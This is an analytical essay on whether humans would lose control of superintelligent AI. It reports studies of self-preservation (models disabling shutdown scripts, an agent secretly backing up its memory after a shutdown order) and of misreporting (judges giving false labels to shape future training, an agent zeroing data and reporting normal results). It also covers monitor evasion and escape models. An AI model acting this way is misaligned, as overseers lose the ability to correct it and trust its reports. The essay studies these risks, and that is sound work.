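Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with AlphaGo+++, an imagined and vastly improved version of the program that plays Go. According to the standard argument, it would realise that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But the argument also requires that it never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can reason about things outside the game would not also question its goal. If it cannot reason about things outside the game, it will keep playing Go and threaten nobody.

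AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* raises a similar worry about the word "goal-directed". Companies may want AI that pursues goals, but the kind of goal pursuit that makes a product useful may not imply a drive to control everything.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but argues that it would judge any new goal by the goals it already had, just as Gandhi would judge the button that made him stop wanting peace by his current desire for peace. An AI whose goal was to make paperclips, if it considered preserving ecosystems instead, would compare how many paperclips each goal would lead to, and would usually keep the one it had.

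Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy the paperclip-maker and every paperclip it finds, but offer to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the paperclip-maker adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. The paperclip-maker would then change its goal, because doing so would result in more paperclips.

He also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from believing it. A superintelligent Go player could consider any thought a human can, including that the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence would help it see that this is false. If "better" means "wins more games of Go" to such a system, it will also reject the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins. On this view, the system can think well about ethics without being motivated by it.

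The reply fails if what Häggström calls the Moral Realism Tall Order is true. It combines three claims: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that whoever learns them must act on them. Häggström is sceptical but cannot rule this out, so he concludes that the possibility lowers the risk without removing it.

Häggström also finds a circular step in his own reasoning. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked why a superintelligence could not see that preserving ecosystems is a worthier goal than making paperclips. Häggström answered that an AI that switched goals for this reason would never have had making paperclips as its final goal. He admits that this answer has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal, which is part of the theory he was defending.

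Häggström makes the stronger argument about the two kinds of intelligence, provided that the Tall Order is false. Müller and Cannon call the line between thoughts that move the system to act and those that don't arbitrary, and he gives a principled place to draw it, between means and ends. But the exchange is about what a superintelligence would want, and both sides barely discuss the premise about control. Häggström traces it to Turing, who wrote in 1951 that people should at some stage "have to expect the machines to take control", but he doesn't argue for it further, so the exchange gives a reader who doubts the premise no more reason to accept it.

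### Power taken for granted

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that even an AI that wanted to dominate people would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation. To improve itself, it would need faster processors, the infrastructure to run them and robots to act on the world. It could get these only if people worked to give it control of much of the engineered world.

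Pinker calls one kind of disaster story "self-refuting" because it portrays people as clever enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. He thinks such stories overlook how careful modern societies have become. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century.

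Pinker's objection can be put as a charge of circularity, though he doesn't use the word "circular". If a story begins with an AI that already runs the factories and power stations and that nobody can overrule, the author has assumed the escape rather than explained it. The weaker premise that people will give AI wide access doesn't assume the escape. Someone who expects people to stay in control can check this premise by looking at what companies connect their systems to. They can also accept it without giving up their view, because a company that lets an accountant into its bank account can still dismiss the accountant.

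"Cooperation" can also mean different things. An engineer may approve an AI's access to a network, a forged message may trick a clerk into sharing a password, or an administrator may forget to change a server's default password. In some sense all three people help the AI, but only the engineer chose to give it anything. Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful and tamper-proof computer is "Don't build one". This is good advice about a machine that is all-powerful when people switch it on, but it doesn't help with one that becomes powerful later.

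Part of Pinker's case is also out of date. He described AI as limited to problems that have well-defined inputs and outputs and need no step-by-step or abstract reasoning, and he noted that no program had made a move towards taking over the lab. Agents now plan and carry out long tasks, and in 2026 some of them broke out of test environments. That is far from taking over a lab, but people can no longer argue that AI is safe because it has never done anything of the kind.

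The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also doubt that AI would gain power. In a chapter of their book *AI Snake Oil*, summarised in Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, they argue that humans are powerful mainly because of their technology and not their brains, since prehistoric people were only slightly better than other animals at shaping their environment. AI adds to that technology, so they see no reason why an AI acting alone should be more capable than people with AI to help them. They are disputing the premise about power, rather than claiming that the argument is circular.

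*Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the Journal of Cyber Policy, calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". If general intelligence is an illusion, then arguments about superintelligence are about something that doesn't exist, but that too is a different flaw from circularity.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe the worry as a causal chain in which growing capability gives AI systems more power, and growing power leads to loss of control. They write that most people who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop very capable systems from becoming powerful, and so concentrate on aligning them. Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in alignment and would rather keep capable systems from gaining that much power.

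Put this way, the argument is not circular, because capability may not bring power, and power may not bring loss of control. The two sides disagree about which of these steps people can prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, it would be harder for an AI to gain power through persuasion.

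### The rule that every safeguard fails

People also assume loss of control when they answer every proposed safeguard by saying that a superintelligence would get round it because it is smarter. Yampolskiy states the general rule as "Whoever is more intelligent will be in control", and Rudnick's disputed premise, that nothing less intelligent than a superintelligence can limit one, is similar. Yampolskiy adds that people would need a hierarchy of superintelligent systems to control ever more capable ones, and that this leads to an infinite regress. But the regress begins only if a supervisor must be at least as intelligent as the system it supervises, so this argument relies on the same rule.

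Like Rudnick's premise, the rule fails the test unless someone supports it separately. An argument about one particular safeguard is different. If a security engineer says that a monitor reads an agent's emails but not their attachments, anyone can check whether that is true and whether an agent could exploit it.

Some barriers also hold however intelligent the attacker is. A one-time pad encrypts a message by combining it with a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved that the encrypted text gives an eavesdropper no information about what the message says, so a superintelligence could not work it out by thinking harder. It might steal the key or deceive the person who holds it, but it would need access to do so, and how much access it could get is the question in dispute. Nobody knows how to make a whole AI system that secure,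 but the example shows that greater intelligence alone is not a sufficient reason to expect a safeguard to fail.

Some people extend the rule to recovery. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that, if anyone activates a superintelligence before solving alignment, people can never regain control of it or change its goals. This would be plausible if the system had already spread to thousands of machines and taken charge of their power supply, but the claim applies from the moment of activation, when the system may have done neither. Its defenders must therefore either rely on the rule that every safeguard fails or explain how the system would gain these advantages.

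Someone who accepts the rule could instead support it from experience. Engineers have found flaws in almost every large piece of software, so a very capable attacker will probably find one in whatever surrounds a superintelligence. This reasoning is not circular, because a doubter can check the record. But the record also includes many flaws that security teams found and fixed, so it doesn't show that the attacker always wins, and the outcome depends largely on how fast each side works.

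### Whether control must already be lost

Some critics claim more generally that an AI becomes uncontrollable only if control is already lost, because it can override people only with access and resources that control was meant to deny it. If they are right, every argument for loss of control must assume loss of control somewhere, and there is no point in looking for a better one.

The claim can be read in two ways. As a definition, it means only that people do not control an AI that is beyond their control. This is true, but it gives no information about whether AIs will get beyond human control, how often or why.

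Interpreted as a claim about causes, the statement means that people never lose control unless they hand it over at some point. This is a substantial claim, and it can be false. For example, a householder who locks the doors controls who comes in. If a burglar picks the lock, the householder loses that control without giving it to anyone.

In the ordinary sense, control is an ability that people can have and later lose. A critic may reply that the lock must have been faulty, so the householder never really had control. But if the critic treats every break-in as proof that control was missing from the start, then nobody could ever lose it. The critic has gone back to the empty reading and made the same mistake as someone who says that every safeguard must fail.

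The critic is right that an AI needs access to override anyone, but it might not need all of that access at the start. An agent might begin with access that its operators approved, use it to find a password, use the password to enter another machine, and continue from there. Each step would depend on access the agent already had, but the operators would have approved only the initial access.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* also begins with people in control. AI systems then become much better than humans at making decisions, so people probably give them most of the decisions where competence matters. The systems can also often take over decisions that nobody meant to give them, because they are skilled enough to manipulate situations. If AI ends up making most decisions, humans lose control of the future.

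This argument does not assume that control is gone at the start or that people hand over all of it, but it has weak points. People who delegate a decision can often take it back, so they lose control only if something prevents that, such as their dependence on the AI or its resistance. The claim that AI systems could make decisions nobody delegated to them also needs evidence about what safeguards they would face. Without that evidence, it becomes another version of the rule that safeguards fail.

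### How small lapses can grow

A simple model shows how people could lose control without handing it over. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let x be the amount of unauthorised access that an AI has, counted for example in accounts and machines. It changes over time at the rate

dx/dt = g + (a − r)x

Here g is the number of new lapses each month, such as a misconfigured server that lets the AI in. The gain rate, a, is how much further access each unit of unauthorised access yields per month. The removal rate, r, is the share of existing unauthorised access that people find and revoke per month, treated as a continuous rate. If the AI starts with no unauthorised access, then after t months it has

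x(t) = g/(a − r) × (e^((a − r)t) − 1)

as long as a and r differ. If they are equal, access grows in a straight line and reaches g × t.

If g = 1, a = 0.2 and r = 0.5, access rises and then settles near 3.3, where people remove it as fast as it appears. It stays there even though the lapses continue. If the gain rate a is 0.6 instead and nothing else changes, the AI still starts with no access, but its access reaches about 8 after six months, 23 after a year and 100 after two years.

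The difference comes from how much new access each unit produces before people remove it. At a removal rate of 0.5 per month, a unit lasts two months on average. With a gain rate of 0.2, it produces 0.4 of another unit in that time, so each chain of access dies out. With a gain rate of 0.6, it produces 1.2 units, so the chains grow, as an epidemic does when each patient infects more than one other person.

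A critic could object that the lapses are the hidden assumption, since they give the AI its first unauthorised access. If g were zero, x would indeed stay at zero. But the same lapses occur at the lower gain rate, where people remain in charge, so a lapse is not itself a loss of control. Nobody hands anything over in either case. The causal version of the critic's claim is therefore false as a general rule, because the model contains a coherent path from control to growing unauthorised access on which people only make mistakes.

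The model does not show that such a path is likely, or even that access of 100 would mean loss of control. If people raise the removal rate r to 0.7 after two years, access falls to about 37 within another year and eventually settles near 10. They have lost control in the strict sense only if they can no longer bring r above a, or can do so only through extreme sacrifice.

Access might also help an AI avoid removal, for example by letting it read the security team's messages. Suppose the gain rate is back at 0.2, but each unit of access lowers the removal rate by 0.01 until that rate reaches zero. Access then settles near 3.8 if it starts low. But if one bad breach pushes it above about 26, it keeps growing. And if lapses become more frequent than 2.25 a month, access grows without limit even from zero. Operators who had kept up with every problem so far could therefore still lose control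 after a modest change.

Real rates would not be constant, and access would stop growing when there was nothing left to take. A superintelligence might raise a by finding new access faster, but defenders with capable AI of their own might also raise r by finding intruders faster. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that defenders can search for software flaws with the same tools as attackers.

This kind of argument is not circular, because someone who doubts that people will lose control can still estimate the two rates. But its defenders need evidence that a would exceed r for a superintelligence and that people could not reverse this in time. They can measure how quickly today's agents use one stolen password to get another and how long operators take to notice, though it is uncertain how well these figures apply to far more capable systems.

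### Calling AI a tool

Some opponents of the argument make the same mistake in reverse. They reason that AI is a tool, and that a tool by definition keeps to its set task, so AI will not try to escape and will stay under control. But that definition doesn't show whether a particular system is a tool.

Reason's reviewer describes large language models as "prediction without steering", with no goals and no ability to act in the world. The reviewer accepts that companies build agents from them, but says the parts that set goals and plan rely on traditional techniques that engineers can interpret.

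Yudkowsky and Soares give a different account in *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*. Developers trained early models such as GPT-2 only to predict text. They now also use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well it performs a task. For example, ChatGPT may be able to predict that a dirty joke ends with a swear word but still steer towards another punchline because its training discouraged swearing. This steering is modest and doesn't show that the model wants anything beyond its task. But it makes "prediction without steering" a poor description of current models, so nobody can infer from that description that they are safe.

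Pinker makes a similar mistake with the word "intelligence". He argues that a machine smart enough to rewire brains would not cause havoc by misunderstanding a request, because intelligence includes the ability to balance conflicting goals and work out what a speaker means. A superintelligence would understand what people meant. But Pinker also writes that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something", and by that principle a system could understand a request perfectly and still not want to do what the speaker intended.

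*AI is Not Normal Technology* accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of a related leap, from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, and from there to the conclusion that it is normal technology. The paper also rejects their view that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. Gradual change doesn't guarantee control, since access in the model above rises smoothly to 100 over two years.

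But Narayanan and Kapoor rely on more than the label. They propose giving each system only the access its task requires, adding circuit breakers that stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, and making its actions reversible where possible. In the model, limited access could lower the gain rate, and a circuit breaker could raise the removal rate. Engineers can test how well these measures work on existing agents, whether or not anyone calls those agents tools.

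## Whether a capable AI would seek power

The best-known attempt at a non-circular argument for loss of control starts from an AI's goals. According to this argument, resources, access and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a capable AI would seek them whether or not anyone meant it to. This would explain why an AI might use unauthorised access to gain more, which the gain-and-removal model assumed.

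### Instrumental convergence

Suppose a company builds an AI to prove mathematical theorems. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that it could use money to hire research assistants or to pay for computers that search for proofs. It would also benefit from staying switched on, since it can't prove anything when it is off. An AI with a quite different goal, such as winning an election, could use the same things.

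Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means serve so many different goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Stephen Omohundro argued for it in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012. The means usually listed include self-preservation, self-improvement and acquiring resources. The claim doesn't cover every goal, because an AI that aimed to do nothing would have no use for resources.

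Some of the items are also in doubt. Bales and colleagues cite the legal scholar Peter Salib's argument that an AI might avoid improving itself because it might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor, which is the same alignment problem that people face.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims in Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence, that certain means would help with many goals and that many agents will pursue those means. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals may therefore choose not to pursue a means that would help with some of them.

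How much power an AI would seek also matters. Most people want a salary, few would rob a bank to get rich, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. The argument for loss of control depends on what Thorstad calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", the claim that many intelligent agents would probably seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its own. He argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish this claim.

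### Carlsmith's six premises

In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the argument into steps and gave each a probability. The premises below follow Thorstad's restatement, and all concern the period up to 2070.

| Premise | What it concerns | Carlsmith's probability in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| People will be able to build powerful AI agents at a feasible cost | Capability | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to do so | Human incentives | 80% |
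| Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | The AI's motive | 40% |
| Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways | The AI's motive | 65% |
| The problem will grow into the full disempowerment of humanity | Failure of correction | 40% |
| This will be an existential catastrophe | How bad the outcome is | 95% |

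Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so Carlsmith could multiply them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His original figures also allow a rough estimate that is closer to testing the necessity claim. If powerful agents are feasible and the incentives to build them are strong, the chance of full disempowerment is 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40, or about 10%. However, his "powerful" agents could fall short of superintelligence, and he might have given a higher figure for superintelligent ones.

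The premise about disempowerment is close to the claim that people will lose control. Someone who expects people to stay in control could accept all the earlier premises, because an AI might seek power and fail to get it. The premise therefore needs separate support, and Bales and colleagues give three reasons why an AI might succeed. It might be far better than people at tasks that help it gain power, such as spreading misinformation or designing weapons. Software is easy to copy, so many AIs might work together. People might also hand over power voluntarily, for example by letting AI control military drones.

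A doubter can examine each of these reasons, so the argument isn't circular. But the reasons show only that correction might fail.

Critics have also challenged the other premises. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued in 2022 that machines would never be capable enough to rule the world. That position is harder to hold now. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow down. Other philosophers dispute the last premise, arguing for example that wiser beings might replace humanity. Their objection matters for how bad the outcome would be, but people would have lost control either way.

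### How goal-directed AI would be

The premises about incentives and motive both depend on what it means for an AI to have a goal. Katja Grace, who wrote the list of counterarguments for AI Impacts, describes an extreme case called a utility maximiser, which always does what best promotes one fixed way of valuing outcomes. Such a system would have a reason to control anything that gave it leverage. It could come into conflict even with a system whose goal seemed compatible. If one system's goal is to make everything red and the other's is to make everything a cube, red cubes would satisfy both goals, but the systems may still fight over the energy needed to make them.

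No physical system can do all the calculation that perfect maximising requires, so real systems only approximate it. Grace describes a range from an ordinary thermostat, through a better one that might also open and close the windows, to a system that buys research and builds a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

Companies may not want an AI that pursues its goals in every way it can. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. An AI that runs a shop might plan and forecast well without taking every opportunity to raise profits. Some designs may have no goals of their own.

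Supporters of the argument reply that inconsistent systems have a reason to become more consistent, and so more like maximisers. Grace accepts that there is some pressure towards consistency but doubts that it always works. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It might notice a conflict between oranges and pears and decide to value them equally, but its preferences would still run in a circle.

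An AI whose goals end with today's task has little use for power that it would gain next year. Similarly, a person who cares most about winning a timed chess game should not spend the time gathering resources to become a better player. But this objection is weaker when power can be gained quickly, because a stolen password may help with a task within minutes.

Grace also questions whether imperfect alignment would be disastrous. People's values differ too, and an AI's might fall within the human range. She compares learning values with learning faces. A child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose, but image generators trained on many photographs almost never do.

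Grace acknowledges that the comparison fails if training produces a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its developers want. Developers can see that a generated face has a nose, but they can't tell a system's motive from good behaviour during training alone, because different motives can produce the same behaviour.

Grace's objections do not establish where real systems will fall on the range from thermostat to utility maximiser. That depends on how developers train them.

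### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put instrumental convergence on a mathematical footing in 2021. Their model has a finite set of states, such as rooms in a building, and an agent that moves between them and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to collect future reward from there:

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

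Here s is the agent's current state, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about the future. V\* is the largest total reward the agent could get starting from s, with later rewards counting for less, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

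Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options tend to have more power, and that moving towards them tends to be the best choice. For example, suppose an agent must choose one of four permanent outcomes, only one of which is shutdown. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the outcomes, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. In the other 18, the agent does best by avoiding shutdown. If there were 99 outcomes in which the agent stayed on, avoiding shutdown would be best in 99% of the assignments.

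Thorstad doesn't dispute the mathematics, but he raises three problems with what people infer from it. One is that "power" here means only the ability to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that disempowering people could leave an agent with fewer others to interact with, so an agent that wants to keep its options open might not favour it.

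Thorstad also describes how developers could reverse the result by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent could move freely inside Dreamland but could never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most assignments of reward favour going there. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict how it would respond to shutdown.

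His remaining objection is that these fractions don't measure how likely an agent is to act in a given way. Thorstad would value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If he swapped the two numbers, he would favour robbery. So half of the possible assignments favour robbery, but that doesn't make it luck that he isn't a robber. If blackmail and murder were added as options, three quarters of the assignments would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one.

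This objection succeeds against anyone who treats the 99% in the example as a probability, because developers do not pick an AI's goals at random from all possible goals. In a 2023 paper, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár addressed part of this problem by considering only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that such an agent is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But their result holds only if training leaves many goals open without favouring the harmless ones, and Thorstad expects language model training to favour them.

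### The argument from training

Developers can unintentionally give an AI the wrong goals in two well-known ways. They may reward the wrong thing. For example, a simulated agent rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. Or they may reward the right thing in too narrow a range of situations. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when it was put in a setting with plenty of keys.

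Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems and that language models have a much better grasp of what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

This is good evidence that the model can recognise an absurd reading of an instruction, but weaker evidence about how an agent would act when breaking a rule would help it finish a task. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that a model may explain safety rules well in conversation and still fail to apply them while working. Baum's main example is the agent that left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face despite safety instructions it appeared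 to understand.

Christiano gave a version of the argument in a series of public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to Field (2026), *Sock puppets*, he and Geoffrey Hinton argued that developers train AI to score well on tasks rather than to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading. In training from human feedback, which Christiano pioneered, a high rating shows that the rater liked the answer, not that the answer is correct or that the model has the intended goal.

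Baum analyses the incentive. Suppose an agent earns a reward for completing its mission and pays a penalty whenever an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Let B be the extra reward that it can expect from breaking the rule, P the penalty and q the chance of getting caught. If the agent keeps the mission reward even when the monitor catches it, breaking the rule pays when:

B > q × P

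An example with invented numbers shows how more training can make an agent less safe, as Baum warns. Suppose breaking the rule gains the agent 40 extra points on average, and the penalty for being caught is 200. Training then favours breaking the rule whenever the monitor catches less than 20% of violations. If the monitor catches 30% at first, the agent scores higher by following the rule. But if the agent gets better at avoiding the monitor with more training, and the detection rate falls to 10%, breaking the rule still gains 40 points while the average penalty is only 20.

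A better monitor would help, but Baum thinks it would lead to a contest in which developers would have to prevent every failure if the AI were dangerous enough. Separate training in good behaviour may not solve the problem either, because an agent that can tell this training from ordinary work could learn to follow the rules only during the training.

The inequality describes what the reward favours, not what a particular model has learned. A model may never discover a violation that raises its score, or it may learn a general habit of honesty that holds even when dishonesty would score higher. Gaming a score also isn't always power-seeking. An agent that edits a test so that its faulty program passes has cheated, but it has gained no lasting access. Training rewards power-seeking only where extra access or freedom from oversight raises the score.

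Developers may also be making progress. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that found the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If a monitor measured the cheating, the lower rate could mean that models cheat less, which would count against the argument, or that they hide it better, which would support it.

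A case from Anthropic's research on cheating shows why good behaviour is hard to interpret. According to CyberScoop, a Claude model turned down an offer that involved building a backdoor, a hidden way into a system. The model wrote in its reasoning that refusing "might mean missing an opportunity to remove my safety constraints", but it refused because it judged the risk of getting caught too high. A monitor that recorded only actions would have counted the refusal as a success.

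### Tests of shutdown

In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research tested whether language models would let people switch them off. Each model worked through a set of simple maths problems on a computer it could operate. Partway through, it received a warning that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Some models disabled the script and kept working. In an early round, OpenAI's o3 did this in 7 of 100 runs despite an instruction to allow the shutdown, and far more often without that instruction.

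Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found a simpler explanation for the result, which looks like a small example of instrumental convergence because a model has to stay on to finish the problems. The models were told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which mattered more. When the two researchers added that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

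A model that valued staying on more than following its instructions would have had the same reason to resist after the change, so the early result is poor evidence of a drive to survive. It still matters for safety, because operators often write ambiguous instructions.

Palisade's later tests, which covered newer models including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, suggest that ambiguity isn't the whole explanation. In some versions of the tests, a model sabotaged the shutdown script in up to 97% of runs, despite explicit instructions not to interfere. But the rate changed a great deal with the wording, and models obeyed less often when the command was in the operator's standing instructions than in the user's message. Behavior driven by a strong and stable motive to avoid shutdown would probably depend less on such details.

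Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe a simulated case in which the instruction was clear. They told an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to comply gracefully if its operator ordered a shutdown. When the order came, the agent copied its memory files to a public website and asked readers to make copies. When the operator told it to remove the backup, it took down the public request but made a secret copy. This behaviour is closer to what instrumental convergence predicts. But Lynch and colleagues were deliberately searching for failures and give no rate for this one, so the case doesn't show how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

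### Grading other models

The same study gave models a chance to influence how a developer would train future models. Lynch and colleagues used 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. Some instructions involved experiments meant to distress AI systems, and others involved surveillance of citizens. A second model, acting as judge, had to label each transcript "compliant" or "non-compliant" based on whether Claude had followed the instruction, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

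In the standard version, the judge read that developers would use "non-compliant" transcripts as negative examples, to discourage similar behaviour in future models. A truthful label would therefore help to train away the refusals. In the reversed version, developers would use "compliant" transcripts as negative examples, so a false label would help to train away the refusals. A third version did not say how developers would use the labels. Each judge graded 90 times in each version.

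In the standard version, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 74.4%, and three other Claude models between 62% and 83%. Models from other companies gave it far less often, from 1.1% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. Mythos Preview's rate fell to 27.8% when the prompt didn't mention a consequence and to 16.7% in the reversed version. Opus 4.8's rate fell to 3.3% in the reversed version.

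Some judges may have made honest mistakes because the question was unclear, since a model that refuses a harmful order could be complying with its developer's wider rules. Lynch and colleagues therefore added a stricter definition that counted any refusal as non-compliance. Under this definition, wrong labels from Mythos Preview fell to 6.7%, but it gave no valid label in 75.6% of cases. Most of the missing labels from Claude judges were deliberate refusals to grade.

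Another test kept the original definition but let judges formally decline. Claude judges usually declined, but still gave the wrong label in 4.4% to 26.7% of cases, depending on the model. In the reversed version, the figure was never above 3.3%. The remaining errors are hard to explain as confusion, because the judges could decline and the transcripts hadn't changed.

In a smaller experiment, the graders were AI auditors that had just tested another model themselves. In the standard version, Opus 4.6 mislabelled all 10 of its runs, Sonnet 4.6 mislabelled 7 of 10 and GPT-5.4 mislabelled none. None of them made a mistake in 30 runs of the reversed version.

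This is better evidence about motive than the early shutdown tests, because changing only the consequence changed the behaviour. The Claude judges acted as if, beyond grading, they aimed to preserve a type of behaviour in future models. Instrumental convergence predicts that an agent will protect its values from retraining. Doing so also weakens people's ability to correct AI, because developers who train on false labels don't get the model they intended.

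But the judges didn't acquire money, computers or access, and the behaviour they protected was refusing to do harm. The gap between Claude and other models may also come from the choice of transcripts. Lynch and colleagues picked refusals of a kind that Claude models tend to think important, and other models might mislabel transcripts about something else.

They also found covert sabotage in simulated work at an AI laboratory. There, an agent had objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on its own inner states, but its managers had decided to go ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced the data the experiment depended on with zeros and reported that everything had gone normally. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly, but most of them sometimes blocked or changed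 the experiment without permission and told the team.

Even careful experiments may not show how a model behaves elsewhere. Christiano warned in his lectures that AI systems "can become aware that they are being tested" and already adjust to what they think an evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). In the laboratory scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. That difference is too small to show that suspicion caused the sabotage.

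A model can also look safer because it recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals for being in a test, and its rate of blackmail in an earlier scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. Low rates in tests may therefore understate the danger, though the amount will differ between models and scenarios.

### How strong a conclusion the premises support

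If all of Carlsmith's premises come true, people will lose control, but that wouldn't show that the loss was inevitable. The premises are forecasts about what people will build and how well they will correct it, and a forecast can be correct even if people could have prevented the outcome. Instrumental convergence is only the claim that many agents will probably pursue certain means, so it can't support a conclusion about every possible superintelligence.

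The argument's defenders mostly accept this. Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat such arguments "as aiming at plausibility rather than very high probability or proof". In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) are far more pessimistic, and expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. But they call it "very likely", rather than certain, that a superintelligence would pursue the wrong goals, and they think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe.

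Christiano describes a takeover as a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as someone trying to stop the US military. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him as putting the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Those odds are a strong reason to slow down, as Christiano recommends, but they also mean there is a large chance that people stay in control.

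Proving that a superintelligence would want power would not prove that humans must lose control of it. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, treats controlling an AI's motives and controlling its options as separate tasks. If developers fail at the first, they can still try to deny the AI any option that would let it take power.

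## Whether the less capable can control the more capable

If developers cannot be sure what a superintelligence wants, they have to limit what it can do, and the people who set those limits will be less capable than the system. Yampolskiy's rule that the more intelligent party is always in control implies that such limits would fail. The rule needs independent support. Its defenders look for that support in nature and history, where its critics also find counterexamples.

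### Gorillas and conquistadors

Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people do. Bostrom used gorillas as an example in a 2015 radio interview, where he said that intelligence explains human power over other animals, and that machines more intelligent than people "could be very powerful relative to us". Hinton has pointed to the lack of examples of "more intelligent things being controlled by… less intelligent things".

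In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, Brock (2026) objects that the gorilla comparison illustrates helplessness without explaining what causes it. To apply the comparison to AI, someone would have to say what the machine can accomplish and how that would give it power over people who may oppose it. Brock complains that podcast guests skip these steps, going from "better at a task" to "generally smarter" and then to a machine that chooses its own future. He is right that the comparison cannot replace an argument. But Bostrom only said that such machines "could" be very powerful, and the argument from instrumental convergence is meant to supply the missing steps.

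Some causes of human power over gorillas also apply to AI. People have language, build on what earlier generations learned and cooperate in large numbers. AI systems learn from human writing, and many copies can work together. But people also design AI systems, choose what they learn, can test them before release and supply the electricity they run on. Gorillas never had any of these forms of control over people.

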